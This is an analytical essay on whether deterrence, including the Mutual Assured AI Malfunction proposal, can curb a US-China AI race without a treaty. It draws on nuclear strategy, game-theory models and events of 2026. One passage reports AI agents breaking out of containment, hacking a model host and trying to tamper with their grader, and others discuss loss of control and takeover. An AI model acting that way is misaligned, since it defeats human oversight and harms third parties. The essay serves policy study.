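# Can Deterrence Prevent Dangerous AI Races Without Global Cooperation?

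## What deterrence means and what an AI race is

Deterrence means discouraging an actor from doing something by making it expect that the harm to itself or the chance of failure will outweigh the gain. States have long practised it, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each needed to stop the other from using nuclear weapons and no higher authority could restrain either of them. An AI race is a contest in which states or companies develop artificial intelligence faster than they would without rivals, because each fears what a rival would do with a lead.

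No treaty limits the AI race, so some strategists have asked whether threats could limit it instead. The best-known answer comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The idea draws heavily on nuclear strategy, where small differences between terms matter a lot.

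### Threats and strikes

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep a rival from starting something. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is the use of threats to make a rival stop or reverse something it is already doing. The United States practiced deterrence for forty years by promising to fight if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. President Kennedy turned to compellence in October 1962, when he used a naval blockade and the threat of an attack to make the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. Compellence is usually harder because the government being threatened has to back down publicly, whereas a deterred government can pretend it never wanted to act.

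Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial makes an act likely to fail. In the Second World War, Switzerland fortified the Alps and mined its own tunnels and bridges, so that an invader would have had to fight hard for a wrecked railway. Punishment threatens the attacker with harm even if the act succeeds. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet cities in reply to a nuclear attack. Carrying out that threat would not have saved any American cities. If the threat deterred Soviet leaders, it did so only because they valued their own cities.

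When deterrence fails, or a government stops trusting it, the alternative is to strike first. Strategists distinguish two kinds of first strike. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks an enemy is about to attack. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was really going to attack. A state attacks preventively when it expects a rival to be much stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was years from having a bomb. Preventive attacks are much harder to justify because the threat is years away, rather than hours or days, and much could happen in that time to make war unnecessary.

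### How mutual assured destruction works

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate devastatingly after being hit. It depends mainly on each side's ability to strike back even after an attack.

Suppose a country owns 1,000 nuclear warheads and its enemy is considering a surprise attack that would destroy 95 percent of them. The fifty that survive could destroy fifty cities, and it's hard to think of any gain that would be worth that, so the enemy doesn't attack. Now suppose the same 1,000 warheads sit at a handful of airfields, where one attack could destroy them all. The arsenal is just as big, but the threat to retaliate is nearly worthless because the attack would leave no warheads to carry it out.

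A vulnerable arsenal is more dangerous in a crisis. Its owner knows it may lose everything by waiting, so it has a reason to fire first. The enemy can work this out too, and has a reason to fire even earlier. War can start this way even if neither government wants it. In the late 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that deterrence depends much more on the force that would survive an attack than on the total force. Strategists call the ability to hit back with that surviving force a second-strike capability. Nuclear powers spend so much on submarines that hide in the ocean, missiles in hardened silos and mobile launchers because they want to keep this capability.

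Under MAD, therefore, a technology that only detects weapons or defends against them can be as dangerous as a new bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that advanced AI might deliver: sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop a weakened counterattack. The United States tried to build such a missile defence in the 1980s, through the Strategic Defense Initiative, but failed. If AI made one possible, a nuclear-armed state could lose its deterrent without being attacked.

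It is less certain than its supporters suggest that MAD prevented nuclear war. As the theory predicts, no nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945, but the Cuban crisis came close enough to war that luck can't be ruled out as the explanation. MAD also didn't stop the superpowers from fighting through proxies in Korea, Vietnam or Afghanistan. At most, it deterred nuclear attacks between nuclear powers, which are very easy to recognise.

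### What the racers might build

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that changed the official American name for artificial intelligence to "Super Intelligence", or SI. A White House statement about SI may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. In the technology industry, the term usually means AI that surpasses human capability, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The arguments about deterrence concern superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

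The route there that worries strategists most is an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design their successors through fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. In principle, the copies would match the output of a million researchers working around the clock. Overall progress would presumably speed up by much less, because research also needs chips and experiments, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

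AI that merely helps human researchers isn't "fully autonomous", but the gap between the two has been shrinking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this process as starting across the industry.

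A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist its holder. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could coerce its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but could not escape their nuclear retaliation. Superintelligence might give a state a strategic monopoly because it would speed up the invention of every other weapon and of defences against them.

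*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) challenges the assumption that the country with the best AI model would dominate the world. Somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to where the fighting is, and a country may be ahead in models but behind in robots or electricity. This objection seems right about the leads that companies trade from month to month. It is less convincing about superintelligence, which could presumably help with the factories too, although nobody knows how quickly. That uncertainty complicates deterrence, because a government that only suspects its rival is close to an unbeatable lead may already feel it has to act.

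Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It could happen gradually, as armies and companies grow too dependent on automation to switch it off, or because somebody deliberately releases a dangerous system. It could also happen by accident, if an intelligence recursion moves too fast for its safeguards, and this is the route most closely tied to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a recursion run at full speed would lead to loss of control by default. That is a judgement nobody can test safely, because a failed test of the later stages would itself be a loss of control.

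Smaller failures have already happened. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers.

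### Three ways a race does harm

People who call the AI race dangerous often have quite different dangers in mind.

One danger is that haste causes accidents. Testing takes time, and a developer who fears losing will be tempted to do less of it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, whose scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could persuade themselves to accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative looked like defeat. Ten percent is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. Such an accident would also spread beyond the country that caused it, so every state has an interest in how careful the others are.

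An AI race could also lead to war between the racers before anyone has built a superintelligence. A state that sees its rival about to pull far ahead has a motive for preventive attack, and sober people took such ideas seriously in the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were nearing human-level AI, they could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the American lead became durable.

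The remaining harm is domination by the winner, which can happen without an accident or a war. The AI does what its owner wants, and everybody else has to live with that. The winner might be a state that uses AI surveillance to make its rule permanent, but it could also be a company or a person. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) reproduces posts in which Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, names two outcomes to avoid: losing control to AI, and a single company or person imposing a worldview on everyone else.

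Reducing one of these harms can easily make another worse. If one country is far ahead, it can slow down and test its systems, which makes accidents less likely. But its rival sees that lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. If the countries are nearly even, neither can dominate, but they can't slow down for safety without falling behind.

### What "without global cooperation" covers

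It would be a mistake to picture a choice between a world treaty and nothing. Cooperation between rivals comes in degrees.

At the lowest level of cooperation, governments have no contact, and each watches the others and does what suits it. A state may still be careful for its own sake. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls one version of this "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each reduce the risks of their own AI because their own security requires it, whatever the other does. The phrase appears in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

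Tacit restraint goes a little further. Each side holds back partly because the other does, without a signed agreement. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. The US government knew, but both governments kept quiet because acknowledging it publicly would have created pressure for a wider war.

Two-power understandings come next. Rivals state these openly but may be bound by them very loosely. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a modest example. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further, abolishing a whole class of weapons and letting each side send inspectors to the other's sites. Such inspections are a form of verification, which means the methods one state uses, with another's consent, to check what that other state is doing.

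The fullest form of global cooperation is a verified worldwide treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is about the closest example, since nearly every state has joined it and it has its own inspectors.

"Without global cooperation" covers everything below that top step. Two governments could have a hotline, a list of forbidden acts and inspectors in each other's datacentres and still lack global cooperation. Showing that deterrence could work without a world treaty is therefore a much weaker result than showing it could work between governments that don't speak to each other.

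### The race in late 2026

The United States and China lead the AI race. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and will be hard to catch. Estimates of how far China is behind vary. In September, Trump put the American lead at a year to a year and a half, and added that some people say two. Yet Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Washington is trying to widen the gap by restricting China's access to chips. In mid-November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas datacentres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

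Leaders of the American AI companies have begun asking to slow down. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, and on 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Four days later, Amodei published a three-step plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman backed the call on 14 September and said companies most needed the state's help with international coordination, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA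 se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

Both men insisted that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Amodei, who heads an AI company, believes AI may soon be catastrophic but still won't give up the lead. As Bauschard reports his argument, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because slowing any further would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

Neither government took up the idea. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race. In Beijing, a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the talk as fearmongering that would hamper global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". In it, Amodei had asked China to cooperate while asking Washington to keep the best chips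 away from China. China's leaders don't deny the danger, and Xi Jinping warned in June about a "loss of control", but they read an American proposal to slow down as a request that China stay behind. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, also found this suspicion among outside observers.

The two governments have agreed on some smaller things. At a Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary and sets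 no limit on speed. In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy.

The United States and China therefore have one of the looser two-power understandings. They have promised to talk, but neither has promised to build anything more slowly. Amodei has since turned to domestic law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a recursion. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

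## Why states race, and when self-interest alone would stop them

An AI disaster would hurt the country that caused it along with everyone else, so a government might be careful even if nobody threatened it. So far, self-interest has led to little such caution. Xi and Amodei both fear a disaster, yet neither wants his side to fall behind. This may be a mistake or a sensible response to a bad situation.

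Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help tell these apart. Its models of AI races are crude, and their numbers are mostly guesses. They're still useful because a modeler has to write down what a state gains by racing and what would have to change for it to stop.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents one of the simplest models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries are trying to build AGI, and exactly one will build it first. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk.

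The winner receives a payoff A, which covers new markets, influence over technical standards and military advantage. The loser still receives B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

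Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 25 percent and c is 10. The table shows each country's expected payoff, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

For instance, a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of a payoff of 100 and a 25 percent chance of a payoff of 20. Its average payoff is 80, or 70 after subtracting the cost of 10.

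Country 1 does better by accelerating, whatever Country 2 does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if Country 2 holds back, and 50 rather than 30 if Country 2 accelerates. Country 2 can reason the same way, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who betray each other when both would have done better to keep quiet.

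In general, accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the country pays c for it. Accelerating is therefore the better choice against any rival when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In the example, the left side is 20 and the right side is 10. If a country is sure its rival is already accelerating, it does better to race, however large c is. The rival has already created the risk, so holding back would only lower the country's own chance of winning.

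That conclusion depends on Abraham and colleagues' questionable assumption that both countries suffer the full harm whenever either one accelerates, even if the careful country wins. Suppose instead that the harm occurred only when a country that had accelerated won. Holding back against a racing rival would then do some good, because the careful country would still have a 25 percent chance of winning. With the numbers above, a country would hold back even against a racing rival once the harm from a disaster exceeded 80. Much of the disagreement between models of AI races is about whether one state's restraint makes everyone safer or just leaves its rival to create the same risk.

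### Choosing more than once

Real governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country can now threaten to accelerate if the other does. In the strictest version of this threat, called a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

With the same numbers and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country that breaks the arrangement gets 70 if AGI arrives immediately, but only 50 if it arrives later, because by then the country's rival is racing too. The average payoff is 52, which is less than the 60 the country could get by holding back, so self-interest is enough to keep both countries from racing.

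Cheating becomes more attractive as AGI gets closer. If the chance that AGI arrives in each round is 50 percent, a country does equally well by cheating or holding back, and above that it does better to cheat. Countries therefore have the least reason to hold back when racing is most dangerous. If both countries know which round will be the last, they may never hold back at all. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both will cheat then. That leaves them nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first.

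Abraham and colleagues account for the returns each country earns from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. These returns can make cooperation stable if joint restraint earns more than a joint race and AGI is probably far off. But it's not obvious that restraint would earn more, given how much money companies now make by releasing models quickly.

The punishment also works only if a country notices that its rival has cheated, so a "round" is the time it takes to notice and respond. Each round would be more dangerous if an intelligence recursion compressed years of progress into months, or if the rival was good at hiding its work.

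### If the game is a stag hunt or chicken

Suppose the countries again choose only once, but the cost of disaster, c, is 30 instead of 10. Two careful countries still get 60 each, but a country that races alone now gets 50, so neither has a reason to race if the other is careful. If both race, they get 30 each, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets only 10.

This is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares goes hungry. The two stable outcomes are that both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

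In this example, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than 20 divided by c. That chance must exceed two in three when c is 30, but only one in five when c is 100. Fear of disaster therefore helps by reducing how much trust a state needs, though it can't help a state that is certain its rival will race.

People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt are therefore mostly disagreeing about how large c is compared with the prize, and nobody has measured either one.

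In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. An AI race could be a game of chicken if two reckless projects were much more dangerous than one. Suppose c is 10 when one country accelerates and 40 when both do. A country facing a racer now gets 30 by holding back and 20 by racing, so it should hold back. Each country would still much rather be the one that races, because racing alone pays 70.

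A race that works like a game of Chicken provides little safety, because it restrains at most one country and rewards whichever looks less able to stop. A government that stakes its reputation on winning makes backing down harder, somewhat like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see. If both governments do this, neither backs down and the race ends in disaster for both.

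Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic in their basic model, where it arises only if accelerating makes the world safer or the slower country is more likely to win. But they say the game would change if two racers created more risk than one. A single rivalry may contain all of these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, adopting safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken.

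### When knowing more makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that letting each side see the other's progress, a seemingly natural remedy for distrust, can make the race more dangerous.

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

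Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, losing to that rival is as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

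A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak. But a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, which doesn't happen often. When capabilities are public, the teams take risks if they are close in capability, which happens more often. The leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows, so with a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

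The result depends on enmity. If enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when everything is public. Reducing enmity never increases the risk, however much the teams know.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins, which is usually not true of research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It defines "decisiveness" as how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50.

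Public knowledge can then make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where hostility is high, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, luck matters so much that states gain little by cutting corners, and public knowledge makes the race safer. A small lead might be decisive if superintelligence would come from predictably adding more chips, but if it needs ideas that nobody has had yet, public knowledge is probably a good thing.

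They illustrate this with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. That race was close and public, but the Soviets bluffed about their long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so America built faster. By 1961 America had 40 missiles and knew that the Soviets had 4.

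In the missile example, better information might have prevented the panic, but it didn't stop the race. Most of the buildup came after the United States had learned the truth, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

A large gap is not always safe either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) found that a lagging state avoids risky technology, at least until it catches up, if it is weak or only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, high hostility reverses this, and a wider gap then increases risk.

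### The argument that racing defeats itself

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two beliefs that make such a programme attractive should make anyone who holds them afraid to race. The beliefs, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

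A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the datacentres before the project was finished. It might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but that would contradict the second belief. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, but the project would be too big to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win the race itself, but then the racing state couldn't count on winning.

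A state that finishes anyway would own an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, and that AI would threaten the state too if it escaped control. The advantage is decisive only if it comes too fast for rivals to copy, which probably means it also comes too fast for safety methods to keep up. Even if the owner keeps control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so the United States could lose its own democracy even if it beat its authoritarian rivals.

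Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. Each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and will race only if it expects the other to. The more both sides fear a race, the less trust they need, so verification wouldn't need to be perfect.

This is a good argument against starting a race, but it has less force with a government that thinks it is already in one, as their own example shows. Suppose the United States puts the chance that its own project ends in catastrophe at 10 percent. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. Racing is then the safer choice, even for a government that cares only about survival. For holding back to be safer, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below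 10 percent.

Self-interest may also fail to stop a race for other reasons. A government that wants to dominate, rather than just survive, may think winning is worth the risk. The danger to democracy falls mainly on the public, while the officials who decide whether to race may expect to be among those in charge.

### When a pause would be in each state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out how bad a disaster would have to be before states stopped racing of their own accord. It compares racing, which carries a 15 percent chance of disaster if the state wins, with pausing, which carries no such risk but makes winning less likely. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

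The cost of losing control is C, and a safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means that a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). P is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. When the outcome depends mostly on capability and only a little on luck, their conditions come to roughly this:

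- A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C > 5.2 × W × P − 1.
- A state pauses even though its rival is racing if C > 19.7 × W × P − 1.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so that P is one half and W is 1. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, even without a treaty, a threat or trust.

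States can reach that last outcome in this model but not in the RAND model, because here a careful winner prevents the disaster. A state that pauses while its rival races keeps some chance of winning safely, and when C is large enough, that chance is worth more than the advantage it gives up.

The thresholds fall if the loser keeps part of the prize. With a 30 percent share, the upper threshold drops from 8.9 to 5.9. The thresholds also fall if success is much less predictable, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. In that case, the upper threshold drops to about 2.2.

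Suppose one state is ahead and would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice. If C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the other does, since it will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because that is its best chance of winning. The trailing state pauses only when C reaches about 3.6. By this reasoning, it is harder to restrain than the leader.

The model makes a pause look more attractive than it is, though. It assumes that two states that "pause" still compete to build superintelligence, and that one of them gets it with no risk. Under a real moratorium nobody would get it, and no known amount of care brings the risk to zero.

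Roussel and colleagues think the conditions may be closer to being met than people assume, because fear of AI has grown among researchers and the public, and governments have set up safety institutes. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion post, is more cautious and treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question. That depends on how afraid decision-makers are, and Trump has dismissed the warnings.

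### Whether shared fear deters

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared disaster may not slow the race at all, however severe the disaster would be.

Tan's model concerns the last step, when two states are each able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys is the leader, and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI. The Greek letter π is the chance that the AI does what its owner wants, and 1 − π is the chance of disaster. D is the damage that a disaster does to each state. I is the leader's investment, and S is the share of the value that the follower gets. Their payoffs are:

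Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, because a disaster hits the follower as hard as the leader. A state deploys when leading pays more than following. When it compares the two, the damage cancels out, and it deploys if V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Let I be 10, π be 80 percent and S be 0, so that the winner takes everything. The threshold is then 12.5, whether D is 100, 1,000 or large enough to represent the end of the world.

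A state that asked only whether deployment was worth the risk would use a different threshold:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

With D at 100, this comes to 37.5. When AGI is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". At a value of 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each state tries to be the leader. A worse disaster widens the range in which states act against their own interests. If D rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

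Nuclear deterrence works differently. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, V the gain from doing so, I the cost of the strike and D the damage from retaliation. A state that doesn't strike keeps the peace and gets 0. It will therefore strike only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With the same numbers, this threshold is 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000. More destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive, which is how mutual assured destruction is supposed to work.

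The nuclear formula is identical to Tan's upper threshold for AGI when S is 0. Mathematically, the two cases differ only in what happens when a state waits. Waiting brings peace in the nuclear case, whereas in the AGI case the rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

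A small addition to the model shows how much depends on this. Let r be the chance that the rival will deploy if this state doesn't, and suppose that otherwise nobody does. When the winner takes everything, the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

With D at 1,000, the threshold is 12.5 if the rival is certain to deploy, 37.5 if it is 90 percent likely to, and 137.5 if the chances are even. The damage affects the threshold unless a state is certain that its own restraint would be useless. Any doubt about that restores some deterrence, and the same doubt deters more when the disaster would be worse.

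The argument also assumes that both states would suffer equally from a disaster and are equally likely to cause one. In practice, each probably thinks it is the more careful. Suppose a state believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D at 100, its threshold falls from 12.5 to 0, so it would deploy an AGI of any value to keep its rival from going first. In this case, fear of a disaster speeds up the race. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of AI companies who say that they must lead to keep AI safe.

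Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser could count on 40 percent of the value, the suicide region in the first example would disappear. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming too strong to be forced to. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a state can't bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI forfeit a deposit, ideally twice the damage D. For a catastrophe, no state could afford the deposit, and no authority could force the great powers to give it up.

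Monitoring would help for a while. If a leader could confirm that its rival was years from being able to deploy, it could take D into account again and be careful. But a state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan's players can only go first or second, and neither can stop the other's project.

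## The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that fears a rival's project can disable it before the rival finishes, an option Tan's players don't have. Hendrycks and colleagues call any act meant to do this a maiming attack, whether it is covert sabotage or a missile strike.

A small change to Tan's model shows how much this could matter. In the winner-takes-all example, with I at 10 and π at 80 percent, a state that is certain its rival will otherwise go ahead deploys if AGI is worth more than 12.5. Now let m be the chance that sabotage stops a project, whichever side owns it, before it can do any good or harm. The threshold becomes

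I / ((1 − m)π)

Sabotage is a form of deterrence by denial. If m is 90 percent, the threshold rises tenfold, to 125. Sabotage also makes waiting safer, because the rival's project would probably fail too. If the rival stays out altogether, fear of a disaster starts to deter again, and with D at 1,000 the threshold rises to 375.

The idea of stopping AI projects by force is older than MAIM. In March 2023, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he opposed any first use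 of nuclear weapons, and meant that the members should carry out the airstrike even if the other country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. He also wanted them to announce this policy well in advance, because he thought a lack of such clarity had started both world wars.

Yudkowsky wanted an alliance to enforce a ban on its own members as well as on other states. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the threat of force, but without a treaty. Under MAIM, each state acts for itself, and only against projects that look like a bid for dominance, so ordinary AI development can continue.

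### The argument in four steps

The case for MAIM has four premises:

1. If one state alone has superintelligence, it will either dominate everyone else or lose control of the AI.
2. Rival states find both outcomes intolerable, and would rather sabotage the project than wait to see which one they get.
3. Large AI projects are easier to watch and disable than to protect.
4. States know all this about each other.

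If these are true, no state bids for superintelligence on its own, because it expects to lose the project.

Rivals don't need to predict whether the owner would keep control of its AI, because either outcome threatens them. A state that kept control could invent weapons and defences much faster than its rivals, a mismatch Hendrycks and colleagues compare to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. If the owner lost control, rivals would face the same runaway AI as everyone else.

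Promises wouldn't do much to ease rivals' fears, which is another commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could partly address this by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacked this rule. But the United States might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would find it hard to check that the rule was still in place.

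According to the argument, AI projects are vulnerable because they need huge datacentres full of scarce chips. The argument also depends on states understanding the situation, which they can do without a treaty or even a conversation, as long as each government sees the danger and assumes that the others see it too.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a set of responses ordered from mild to severe. A threat to go straight to bombing a datacentre at the first sign of trouble would be hard to believe.

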